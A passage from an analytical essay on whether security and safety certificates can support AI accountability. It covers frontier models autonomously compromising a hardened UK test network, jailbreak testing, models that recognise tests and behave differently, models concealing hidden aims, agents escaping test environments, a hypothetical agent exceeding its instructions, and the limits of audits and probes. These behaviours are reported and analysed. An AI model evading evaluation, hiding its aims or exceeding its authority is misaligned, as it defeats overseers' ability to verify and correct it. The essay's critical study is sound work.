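Some of the people responsible for security at these companies are helping to design stronger protections. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025, wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Its first draft is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). Its acknowledged contributors include OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer. The draft assumes an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

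Under the draft, a developer would keep its most important models on a network with no outside connection. The weights would sit in separate enclaves that run only approved, signed code. A physical limit on outgoing data would prevent anyone from copying the weights out quickly, even if the other defences failed. Unlike RAND's original report, the draft covers tampering as well as theft. Thiergart and colleagues also treat a misaligned model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider threat, but leave specific measures against it to later versions.

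### Baselines written for human attackers

RAND sorted attackers by their resources and skill. An amateur who can get expert skill from an AI model no longer belongs in the amateur category, so a company could keep all its security measures in place and still drop to a lower security level.

In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, produced the strongest evidence of such a change. AISI and the American security firm SpecterOps had built Zero Energy, a simulated network belonging to a fictional research company, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had helped review the design. The network had single sign-on, a dedicated workstation for administrators, and signed or encrypted internal traffic. AISI's earlier test networks contained a deliberate weak path for models to find, but this one had no "intentionally planted route to compromise",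 according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

The models started with a connection to the network but no login details, and had to take control of the research systems. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both successful models ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier tests.

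AISI had made the attack easier in several ways, which Zorz (2026) lists in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. It had disabled the models' safeguards and a Windows feature that protects stored credentials. A misconfigured router let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. Automated software protected individual computers, but no person or AI system responded to intrusions. A competent security team might well have noticed an intruder that spent 15 hours probing the network. But Zero Energy also lacked the old systems and real users that give attackers extra openings in an ordinary company.

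The experiment does not show that these models would succeed against a company at SL3. Even SL1 includes a basic ability to respond to incidents, which Zero Energy lacked, and nobody had certified the network against any standard. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, reports that neither GPT-6 Astra nor GPT-5.6 Sol solved any of the top-level challenges involving real software and hardware. On the challenges rated hard, Astra solved 39%, up from 17% for Sol.

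The speed of change is harder to dismiss. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that in April Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended network. AISI recorded three successes in ten attempts. An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate issued that spring would normally run until 2029, but its value depends on the company's own risk assessment, and one made before April would have assumed much weaker AI attackers. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warns that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". Baselines set with human attackers in mind are probably too low unless companies have since revised them.

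The result also makes theft more serious. Ordinary customers use these models with safeguards on, but someone who stole the weights could try to remove the safeguards. A thief who stole GPT-6.2 Astra would have a tool for breaking into other companies, and the developer could not take it back, even if ordered to.

### What commenters told NTIA

Several participants in the US inquiry into AI accountability thought cybersecurity offered a ready model because its practices were mature and years of legal interpretation had made them consistent and predictable. NTIA cites the trade association USTelecom for this view. NTIA also notes that schemes for certifying cybersecurity and privacy auditors exist and that some are adding AI. These are good reasons to expect that companies could find auditors and that courts would understand the audits, but they are weaker evidence that the audits protect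 the records and models on which accountability depends.

Other commenters thought existing practices were inadequate but could be adapted. Rachel Clinton, Mira Guleri and Helen He proposed that any AI system that collects data be audited at least once a year against ISO/IEC 27001 and NIST's cybersecurity framework. Most of the other suggestions borrowed methods for finding flaws rather than certificates. Anthropic and Microsoft suggested having testers attack a system, and Google DeepMind proposed rewarding people who report weaknesses. The AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance wanted a shared naming scheme for AI flaws, like the one for software vulnerabilities. NTIA called all of these "sound ideas" and singled out the rewards.

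The Center for AI Safety came closest to saying that accountability requires certified security. It proposed that powerful AI systems be certified for information security, safety culture and technical safety before release, according to NTIA's *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024). Engine, which opposed mandatory licensing, warned of a "regulatory moat" that would protect large companies from start-ups. These positions are compatible, because security certification might be worth requiring for the few developers whose models would be dangerous if stolen, even if the cost would be unreasonable for a small firm that builds on another company's model.

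### Where the premises fail

Regulators have often held companies to account for bad security. NTIA reports that the US Federal Trade Commission brought dozens of actions over twenty years against businesses for their data security or privacy practices. In many cases it obtained orders requiring outside audits. Those audits resulted from accountability, so they cannot have been a precondition for it. A breach may also leave the important evidence intact. A thief who copies a model's weights need not alter any logs, and a woman depicted in a deepfake may have her own copy of the image.

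The conclusion is also too strong if it requires security against every attacker. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state with off-the-shelf products and standard practices. If accountability required that much security, nobody could hold any frontier developer to account today, yet Ofcom is investigating Grok. A more defensible conclusion is that better security lets a forum answer more questions, and that some questions cannot be answered without it. For example, if only a company's own logs could show which model produced a harmful answer last March, a forum could not establish this without better security.

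The argument is harder to apply to models with openly released weights. Anyone can download these weights, so RAND sees no value in securing particular copies and excludes such models from its security levels. But open models are too capable to ignore. In AISI's 2025 evaluations of hacking ability, they were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed models. AISI later found a narrower gap, though it cautioned that open models might not match the most recent jumps.

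The premise about control fails for models with published weights. A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer withdraw the model, but it can still explain why it released it, what tests it ran beforehand and which risks it accepted. A court could judge that decision and penalize the developer for it. Continued control is therefore necessary for correcting or withdrawing a model, but not for every kind of accountability. The same reasoning applies to stolen weights, except that the developer has to answer for how it protected the model instead of why it published it.

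The premises about records and model identity still hold for open models, but they apply mostly to whoever runs the model. If a clinic runs an open model on its own computers and the model gives a patient dangerous advice, only the clinic has the logs. Investigators can check whether the clinic's copy matches the published weights, which they could not do with a closed model unless the developer cooperated. But they still need reliable evidence that the clinic was using that copy when the model gave the advice. Someone who runs a model at home may keep no records, and a certificate held by the developer would not change that.

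### Security with and without a certificate

Neither the four premises nor the conclusion is about certification. A company can protect its logs and weights well without being certified. To conclude that accountability requires certified security, one must also assume that outsiders have no other way of knowing whether a company is secure.

Some outsiders have other ways to check a company's security. A regulator with legal powers can send its own inspectors, and a government institute can attack a company's systems with the company's permission. Technology might eventually provide more direct evidence. Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips that can prove their identity and run only authorised code, although current chips fall short of what the draft requires. A company may also admit weaknesses, as Anthropic did in August. Such an admission is persuasive because the company has little to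 gain from it.

A hospital choosing between two chatbots cannot inspect either developer's servers, so a certificate may be the best evidence of security it can get. NTIA quotes a proposal by three advocacy groups that "companies should have to prove their AI offerings are not harmful", rather than leaving the people affected or underfunded agencies to prove harm. An independent certificate is one practical way for a company to provide such proof about security. NTIA thought a voluntary certification scheme could help buyers if it was rigorous and independent, but considered compulsory certification of all AI systems impractical.

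The certificates AI companies now display omit much of what such a buyer needs to know. Neither an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate nor a SOC 2 report shows whether a crime syndicate or a foreign state could steal the weights. The dispute over SL3 persists partly for this reason. According to Anthropic, RAND assessed it from outside. People with inside access have not published a level. Neither side has given outsiders a level based on an examination of the internal systems, which an independent auditor could provide.

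The October 2026 guidance encourages developers to work more with "independent, external auditors" on their controls for testing AI agents, but Johnson notes that the guidance is voluntary. The SL5 draft relies less on outsiders to assess buildings. It adapts US government rules for secure facilities and has the company's own chief security officer or site security manager decide whether a facility passes.

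## The argument that certificates cannot reach misuse and misalignment

Suppose that Calder AI reached the highest of RAND's security levels, so that no state could steal its weights or alter its logs. A paying customer could still use the chatbot to defraud pensioners, and the email agent could still promise refunds that nobody had approved. The main objection to security certificates as a basis for AI accountability starts from harms like these:

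1. Security controls protect a system from people who lack permission to read, change or disrupt it.
2. In misuse, the person who does the harm often has permission to use the system. In misalignment, the system itself is the source of the harm.
3. A security certificate is evidence that security controls work.
4. A security certificate is therefore not evidence that a company has prevented misuse or misalignment.

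The conclusion is only about what a certificate is evidence of. It does not imply that certified companies handle misuse worse than others, or that nobody could design a certificate that covers misuse.

### Three kinds of harm compared

In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, Rescorla (2026) warns that AI systems can misbehave without being attacked, that attackers can craft inputs to control what a system does, and that attackers can use AI as a tool. In *AI Safety Part I*, his Stanford lecture slides, Stamos compares AI harms by who or what causes them.

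| | Security breach | Misuse | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Someone without permission, or an employee who goes beyond theirs | A user, often a paying customer | None needed |
| What needs protecting | The company's data, logs, weights and services | The people whom the user targets | Users, the company and anyone the system's actions affect |
| Test of success | Nobody can read, change or disrupt the system without permission | Harmful users gain little from the system, and the company finds and stops them | The system behaves as intended, even in situations that nobody has tested |

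A company preparing for a security audit lists the assets it has to protect. Calder's list would not include the pensioners' savings, and the chatbot would be working normally while the customer used it to take that money.

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) gives clear examples of systems that are safe but not secure, or secure but not safe, such as a self-driving car that is safe in normal conditions but open to remote hacking, and a medical system that keeps its data secure but is unsafe because of bias. It also notes that it can be hard to decide whether a particular misuse is a failure of safety or of security. A jailbreak, in which a customer tricks a chatbot into ignoring its restrictions, is hard to classify because the customer has permission to use the system but not to use it that way.

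Security controls can also limit the damage that a misused or misaligned system does. An email agent without access to a payment system cannot pay anyone, whatever it tries to do. The objection is therefore too strong if it means that security controls are irrelevant to misuse and misalignment. But they do little about harm that a system can do with the access it needs for its job.

### The context that a model lacks

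Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that developers cannot prevent most misuse by training a model to refuse to help with anything harmful and then having it certified. Whether an output does harm depends on what people do with it, and the model usually has no information about that.

The two computer scientists' main example is phishing. In their own small tests, they found that language models could use public information to write persuasive emails tailored to a particular person. A phishing email might only mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to open a link. The malicious part is the page behind the link, which the attacker has no reason to show the model. The only way to ensure that a model never writes a phishing email is to make it refuse to write emails at all, which would also stop honest marketing.

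An attacker can also split a task so that each request looks harmless. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research on social media in which true but misleading information increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did. A propagandist could ask a strictly truthful model for accurate summaries of real news and add the misleading context elsewhere.

Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so a developer should train its model to refuse such requests. They first listed intimate images made without consent as another exception, then withdrew the example because a model cannot determine whether the person consented. They still consider it worthwhile for a developer to refuse all intimate images, since society loses much less from that than from a ban on emails. A company whose image generator produces sexualised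 deepfakes therefore cannot blame the missing context alone, because it could have refused all intimate images.

In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it or the setting where people use it. The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor do not think that training models to refuse harmful requests is useless.

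Narayanan and Kapoor's argument has also become weaker for some kinds of misuse since 2024. A model that writes one email has almost no information about the crime it is meant for, but GPT-6.2 Astra had to explore AISI's test network to take it over. An AI agent that does a whole job gets much more context, though it may still be unable to tell a criminal from a security tester hired by the network's owner. Narayanan and Kapoor expected some such development and wanted attack testing to give early warning of models that could automate a hacking campaign, from gathering information to hiding the traces.

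They also explain why the idea of a safe model is attractive. If safety were a property of the model, a company would be liable only when its guarantee failed, and a certificate could settle most disputes about responsibility. They call the question of who is responsible without such a guarantee "extremely messy".

### What an auditor can check about misuse

Calder cannot see the page behind a phishing link, but it can see what its own customers do. Narayanan and Kapoor think it is much easier to identify a malicious account afterwards than to judge each request as it arrives. By then, the account may have made hundreds of requests, and an attack can reveal what they were for. The risk of suspension or prosecution may also deter some people. They therefore propose that anyone who hosts a model should have to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. An auditor could check whether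 a company meets such standards, so their case against certifying models supports certifying the practices of the companies that run them.

A company's usage policy is the simplest place to start. An auditor could sample accounts that Calder had flagged for fraud and check what Calder did about each one. To test the monitoring, the auditor could open accounts, imitate a fraudster, and record how long Calder takes to notice. In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor found almost no reliable evidence on how well developers' monitoring worked, because the developers published so little about it. Publishing audit results would help fill that gap.

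Testers can also measure safeguards. The UK government reported in December 2025 that AISI's testers had needed minutes to find a general way around one model's safety rules, but several hours, roughly 40 times as long, for a later generation. The testers could still get past the safeguards of every system they tried, and protection varied between companies. These results would be more useful to a regulator than a pass or fail, because the regulator could compare companies and see whether they were improving. In its guidance on third-party evaluations, OpenAI also treats the strength of safeguards as a testable claim and expects evaluators to share evidence that their results are valid.

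A company's response to abuse is just as easy to audit. A standard could require the company to reply to people who report deepfakes of themselves and to record how long each reply took. ISO/IEC 42001 requires neither, but nothing about AI prevents a later version from requiring both.

Someone has to look for misuse, however, and an audit may not. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes that an audit may concentrate on compliance "when the model is used within reason", which would exclude use by fraudsters. Developers also have reasons not to look hard. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a developer that finds its model can run a hacking campaign, and cannot prevent this, would have to admit to knowingly releasing a hacking tool. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) adds that a risk a company has documented but not addressed can damage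 it more than one it never acknowledged. These incentives are a problem for ISO/IEC 42001, which leaves the assessment of foreseeable misuse to the company. Independent testers have less to lose from unfavourable findings, although Narayanan and Kapoor warn that a few funders with similar views paid for much of the early evidence on biological risks.

These audits could show whether Calder noticed the fraudster after three days or three months and whether it then did anything, though none would show that its chatbot is impossible to misuse. How quickly Calder noticed and how it responded are a large part of what matters for accountability in Bovens's sense, because a forum judges a company's conduct.

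Some of the best defences are outside the developer's control. Email providers scan messages and block known malicious addresses, and a developer's certificate does not cover that work. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers have a moral obligation to bear some of the cost that such defences impose on everyone else, but in 2024 they saw no legal tool to make developers do so.

### Khlaaf on alignment, safety and security

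NTIA welcomed several methods borrowed from cybersecurity, but Heidy Khlaaf had already criticised the way AI developers use them. Khlaaf, now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, wrote *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023) for the security firm Trail of Bits.

Khlaaf bases her criticism on the difference between security, which protects a system from its environment, often including attackers, and safety, which protects the environment, including the people in it, from the system. Security specialists use threat modelling to work out how an attacker might compromise a system, so she considers it a poor way to discover what an uncompromised system might do to people. She also objects to scoring AI harms with methods that were designed for software flaws and are subjective even when used for them.

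"Red teaming" shows how a borrowed term can mislead. In cybersecurity, a red team stages a realistic attack to find out whether an organisation can detect it and respond. AI developers use the term for prompting a model until it produces something harmful, which Khlaaf would call boundary testing or stress testing. When a customer reads that a chatbot has "passed red teaming", the test may have involved no one whose job was to detect an attack. Khlaaf warns that such terms can give a false sense of safety when the work behind them lacks the rigour they imply.

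Khlaaf would keep security methods such as threat modelling as part of a wider safety assessment, because an attacker who takes over an AI system can make it harm people. She distinguishes this assessment from risk management, through which an organisation keeps track of all its risks, and gives the draft of ISO/IEC 42001 as an example of a risk management framework. By her distinction, a certificate for such a framework is not an assessment of any particular chatbot.

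Khlaaf also separates safety from alignment. She treats "value alignment", the effort to make AI systems follow human values, as a kind of system requirement, a statement of what somebody wants the system to do. Safety engineers ask what harm the system could do even if it met that requirement. For example, a self-driving car might be required to move into the correct lane before a turn. A separate safety rule would forbid it to cross into a lane if that forced another driver to brake, speed up or swerve too sharply.

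An image generator can also cause harm without misuse or misalignment. If a company builds one to undress people in photographs, the model is doing what its developer intended, and customers who pay for that feature are not misusing it. A certificate that covered security, misuse and misalignment could still miss harm that a company had planned.

As an alternative, Khlaaf borrows the idea of an "operational design domain" from self-driving cars, where it means the conditions in which a car should work properly. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or in snow. She proposes similar limits for AI, covering the field of use, the users and the people affected. Aviation authorities already work this way, certifying a particular aircraft design against specific requirements rather than certifying a generic vehicle. Khlaaf thinks that the lack of defined limits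 has made general-purpose models practically impossible to assess as a whole, so she would assess each intended use separately.

This would make a certificate much more informative. OpenAI's compliance table shows which products a certificate covers, whereas an operating domain would specify the purposes and users it covers. For example, a certificate might cover a chatbot when it answers adults' questions about train times, but not when it gives medical advice. But developers sell general-purpose models because customers can use them for almost anything, and many people would ignore the limits. A company would have to enforce them, and an auditor would have to check that it did.

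Part of Khlaaf's critique has aged less well. In 2023 she could treat the AI system as something that might fail or that attackers might compromise. AI agents have since escaped from test environments, so network defenders must now also consider what an agent inside the network might try. Threat modelling helps with this because it has always been a method for thinking about opponents.

### The problem of inference

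An auditor checks a sample. For example, she examines forty accounts, finds that the login controls worked, and concludes that they probably worked on the other ten thousand. This is reasonable if the unchecked accounts resemble the ones she examined.

The same logic can give a figure for AI. Suppose testers run a chatbot through 3,000 independent conversations, chosen to be like those it will have with customers, and it never does anything harmful. The testers can then be 95% confident that the chatbot does harm in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. This limit comes from a standard statistical rule, which is to divide three by the number of trials.

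If the chatbot behaves differently when it recognises a test, that figure doesn't show how it behaves with customers. Audits of human organisations have a milder version of this problem, because staff may tidy up before an auditor arrives. A SOC 2 Type II examination limits this by covering a whole period, including months when no auditor was present. Records of past behaviour also help with AI, but only for the model version that produced them, and only for situations that have already come up.

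Hsu and Arnesen (2026) report in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* that many models recognise tests and sometimes change their behaviour, and that all six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. A gap in that direction would make a certificate too pessimistic, which is better than too optimistic, but an auditor who sees only the test results cannot tell the direction of the gap.

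*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) compares a model that has no hidden aims with one that has them but conceals them whenever it is tested. Both models produce the same test results, so a tester cannot use the results to tell them apart. More tests of the same kind would not help, because both models would pass those too.

Real models may not conceal their aims so perfectly, in which case passing a test is some evidence that a model has no hidden aims. Suppose a tester starts with a 10% suspicion that a model has hidden aims, and a model without them always passes. If a model with hidden aims would pass 20% of the time, a pass reduces the suspicion to about 2%. If it would pass 90% of the time, a pass reduces the suspicion only to about 9%. The value of the test therefore depends on how well a misaligned model could hide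 its aims, which nobody knows.

Failing a test is more informative than passing one. Pistillo and Stix (2025), in *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security*, knew of no test that could guarantee that a model tends to behave as intended, although some tests can reveal that it does not. They compare testing to a background check, which may turn up a reason to reject a candidate but cannot prove the candidate honest. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, still write that developers cannot guarantee that AI agents will always behave as intended.

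Seth and Sankarapu consider behavioural tests sufficient to show that a model has a certain ability, or to measure its bias or its robustness within stated limits. They object to using these tests to support claims of absence, such as "this model has no hidden aims" or "this model does not deceive its users". Two certificates based on equally careful testing could therefore deserve very different levels of trust, if tests can support the claim made in only one of them.

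Publishing a standard's requirements creates a further difficulty, because developers may tune a model to a test they know about without making it behave better elsewhere. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) recommends changing test methods over time and keeping some tests secret. A standard could require secret tests without publishing their contents. But the paper predicts that such measures will only narrow the gap between a model's behaviour in tests and its behaviour elsewhere, and concludes that stable behaviour "ultimately requires alignment work, not audit work".

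Developers do not rely on tests alone either. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial audits, and explains where each falls short. Monitoring matters because some failures appear only in use. For example, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company paused internal access to a model that had failed in ways its earlier tests had missed.

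A company can also try to limit the damage its model could do, whether or not the model has hidden aims, for example by requiring a person to approve every payment. Seth and Sankarapu accept that such precautions reduce risk as long as they hold. Auditors can check them with fairly ordinary methods, so certification can reach this part of misalignment most easily. The certificate would cover the precautions, but the model's aims would remain unknown.

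### What a mathematical guarantee covers

Proof might avoid the problem of inference that comes with tests. Researchers on "certified robustness" have replaced tests with proof for a narrow problem. Here "certified" means that somebody has calculated a mathematical guarantee, and no auditor is involved.

An attacker can often fool a system that sorts inputs into classes by making changes that nobody would notice. For example, a program that recognises road signs might mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign after a few small changes to the picture. Certified robustness guarantees that no change to the picture up to a stated size can alter the program's answer.

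In a common method called randomised smoothing, the program classifies many copies of the picture, each with random noise added, and the most frequent answer wins. The guaranteed distance is

r = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

where σ is the strength of the noise, p₁ is a cautiously low estimate of the winner's share of the answers, and p₂ is a cautiously high estimate of the runner-up's share. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations. If σ is 0.5, p₁ is 0.9 and p₂ is 0.1, the distance is about 0.64. Because the shares come from random samples, the guarantee holds with high probability rather than with certainty.

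The guarantee covers every attack within that distance, including attacks that nobody has invented yet, which testing could not do. But it covers only one class of changes. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers between 0 and 1. The method measures a change by squaring the difference in each number, adding the squares and taking the square root. Raising every number by one step on the usual 256-step scale brightens the picture so slightly that hardly anyone would notice, but it produces a distance of about 1.5, well beyond the 0.64 that the guarantee covers.

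Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* that guarantees of this kind are unlikely to cover an attacker who rotates or shifts the picture. The guarantees also show only that the answer would stay the same, not that it is correct. If an attacker has already altered the stop sign so that the program classifies it as a speed limit, the program can calculate a valid guarantee for that wrong answer. A program that gave the same answer to every picture would get a guarantee for all of them.

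The guarantee can even help attackers, who can learn from it where not to search. Cullen and colleagues therefore want companies to share these figures only with people who have trusted access to the model. This restriction is awkward for accountability, which usually benefits when outsiders can see the evidence.

Cullen and colleagues worry most about how people will understand the word "guarantee". A company that believes its model is certifiably robust may neglect other protections, and they suggest that a small organisation might satisfy an auditor just by recording the figures. They acknowledge the reply that a partial improvement is still an improvement, but think the result is more likely to be "security theatre". They argue for this prediction but do not measure how users react, so it is less well supported than their mathematical results.

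These guarantees would not help Calder's victims. The fraudster did not disguise his requests with invisible changes, and the email agent exceeded its instructions without any attacker. To prove that an agent never exceeds its instructions, somebody would first have to define "exceeding instructions" as precisely as one can define the distance between two pictures. Khlaaf adds that engineers determine how a machine-learning system learns but not what it will learn. They therefore cannot derive its behaviour from its design, although they can do so for simpler software.

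### Scope or missing science

Papakonstantinou and colleagues, writing for the Digital Trust Council, accept most of these criticisms and still want certification, but they think current schemes examine the wrong things. They rated ten instruments for governing AI and gave ISO/IEC 42001 high marks for assurance and for covering a system's whole life, but none for evidence of its impact on people. They write that a company could satisfy that standard, pass the European Union's assessment for high-risk AI and follow the NIST framework, and still sell a product that benefits nobody.

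They propose that independent bodies certify deployed systems by their results. They argue that people trust cars because cars must pass tests before sale and somebody tracks accidents afterwards. The lowest grade of an AI certificate would require evidence that many responsible companies already produce, and each higher grade stronger evidence of good results. They reply to the objection that nobody can measure all this yet by saying that frontier developers already have test results, monitoring logs and incident records, which outsiders could verify and put into a comparable form.

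This is the best answer to the objection, and it largely succeeds for misuse, because logs and incident records show what a company's customers did and how the company reacted. It is less convincing for misalignment. An independent body can confirm that a developer reported its tests honestly, but that does not make the tests more representative. A record of results can show that a model has caused no disaster so far, but it is weak evidence about a model released last week or a failure that might happen once in ten years. Seth and Sankarapu add that aviation regulators know most of the ways aircraft fail, and that physics limits what an aircraft can do. Nobody has comparable knowledge about frontier AI.

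The objection covers two different problems, depending on whether a competent auditor could check the matter today if a standard required it. If so, the problem is the standard's scope, which standards bodies could widen. If no known method would let the auditor check it, the science is missing, and a stricter standard would only produce more paperwork.

| Part of the objection | Kind of problem | What would help |
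|---|---|---|
| Companies need not enforce their usage policies or answer victims | Scope | Requirements with measurable results, such as the time taken to find planted test accounts |
| Certificates show nothing about the strength of safeguards | Scope | Independent attacks after each major update, with published results |
| Certificates do not limit what the system is for | Scope | A defined operating domain that the company enforces |
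| The developer cannot see what happens to an output | Scope, but of somebody else's certificate | Standards for email providers, social networks and others who see the result |
| Test results may not carry over to real use | Partly science | Monitoring of real use, and tests that a model cannot recognise |
| Nobody can show that a model has no hidden aims | Science | A method that separates a well-behaved model from one that conceals its aims |

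The most promising research on hidden aims examines a model's internal activity. A linear probe is a simple statistical detector that researchers train on this activity. Seth and Sankarapu cite experiments in which probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. These are good laboratory results, but deception may be rare in practice. If a model deceived its user in one answer out of 10,000, the probe would raise about a hundred false alarms for each real case.

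Outside auditors also lack the access to a model's weights or internal activity that probes require. A law or a contract could solve this part of the problem by giving them permission. Seth and Sankarapu propose a voluntary trial in which an independent body sets the pass mark and the auditor works inside secure hardware, so that the weights stay secret. The auditor would combine a probe with evidence of what happens when researchers switch off parts of the model and how its internals changed during safety training. They consider probes and some smaller switching-off experiments feasible for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For the largest models, secure hardware cannot yet handle the full set of experiments at a reasonable cost.

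Seth and Sankarapu recognise that the trial could replace one kind of weak evidence with another that only looks more scientific. A developer might train its model to satisfy the probe without changing what the model does. They would change their position if, within two or three years, ordinary tests routinely detected hidden aims before release, or if the new methods proved no better than good behavioural tests. If auditors cannot reproduce the internal evidence reliably, Seth and Sankarapu want governments to ask developers to prove narrower claims. A certificate could then truthfully state that testers looked for hidden aims by specified methods and found none, but not that the model has none.

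## Experiments on auditors, scanners and readers of labels

A certificate is accurate about what testers looked for and found only if the testers did the work and reported it honestly. Researchers have studied whether auditors in other industries do this by comparing the auditors' reports with independently established facts.

### Why leniency pays

In the Indian state of Gujarat, many factories that could pollute heavily must buy an environmental audit every year. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports prices from this market that show how an auditor can gain from leniency.

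Plants paid their auditors about 24,000 rupees on average (then about $480). Three plant visits and the analysis of the samples cost roughly 26,000 rupees on a low estimate. An honest auditor therefore lost about 2,000 rupees on the job, while one who made up the readings without visiting the plant kept the whole fee.

The client's power to choose its auditor widens the gap. Suppose a plant pollutes too much, drops any auditor who reports this, and keeps a lenient one for the three consecutive years the rules allow. The honest auditor loses 2,000 rupees, while the lenient one makes a profit of 72,000.

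Fear of punishment could deter auditors from inventing readings. Suppose that an auditor caught doing so would lose a year's fees from 15 plants, the most that one team may audit, for a total of 360,000 rupees. Inventing the readings at one plant saves 26,000 rupees, so it would be unprofitable only if the chance of getting caught there were above about 7%. But the regulator in Gujarat considered the audits too unreliable to use and reviewed them mostly as a formality.

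An auditor of Calder AI would face the same choice with different numbers. The auditor could spend staff time testing the login controls on forty accounts, or copy last year's results in almost no time. Some auditors would do the tests anyway, because they are honest or have a valuable reputation to protect.

Credit ratings show a similar pattern. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, where one agency charged the companies and the other charged investors. Their ratings differed more where the agency that charged companies probably had more business at stake.

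### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Gujarat's rules already included safeguards against this conflict of interest. Auditors needed scientific qualifications and a new licence every two years, had to give up a client after three years, and could lose their licence for a false report. In 2009 and 2010, Duflo and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a stronger remedy.

Their sample consisted of 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. A random draw put 233 plants under a new audit system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

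1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to measure a random 20% of the readings again, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

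The table shows an auditor's profit per audit in rupees if measuring costs 26,000. It assumes that in the second year an honest auditor ranks in the most accurate half and a dishonest one in the least accurate quarter.

| | Old system | New system, first year | New system, second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor who measures | −2,000 | 19,000 | 26,500 |
| Auditor who invents readings | 24,000 | 45,000 | 35,000 |
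| Gain from inventing | 26,000 | 26,000 | 8,500 |

On these figures, cheating still earned more per audit than honest work, even with the bonus. But it no longer helped the auditor keep a client, and honest work now made a profit, which an auditor could lose by cheating. If each plant had a 20% chance of a recheck, an auditor who cheated at ten plants would have about an 11% chance of avoiding every recheck.

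Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took measurements at plants under the old system, where the auditors did not expect to be checked. The auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for fine particles in the air, but the colleges found that 59% did. Of the auditors' readings, 73% fell just below the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Some false reporting continued, since readings for fine particles still clustered below the limit more than they should have.

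In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more violations at the plants under the new system, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. In Gujarat, at least, the same firms became much more truthful when someone other than the client chose, paid and checked them, although earlier work cited by Duflo and colleagues argues that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests.

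About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of this difference, and limiting their influence reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only about 3 percentage points, from 57%, an increase that could be due to chance.

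These two results are consistent because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution. The regulator rarely threatened to close a plant or cut off its electricity when a reading was slightly over the limit, but it did so in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit. In Bovens's terms, better audits gave the forum (here, the regulator) better information, but plants changed their conduct mainly where they expected severe consequences.

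Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they cannot tell how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. About three in ten plants filed no audit in a typical year, and the dirtiest plants may have been the most likely not to file. Two years may be too short to tell whether auditors and the colleges would start to collude. The researchers tentatively estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300.

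### Rechecking an AI company's auditor

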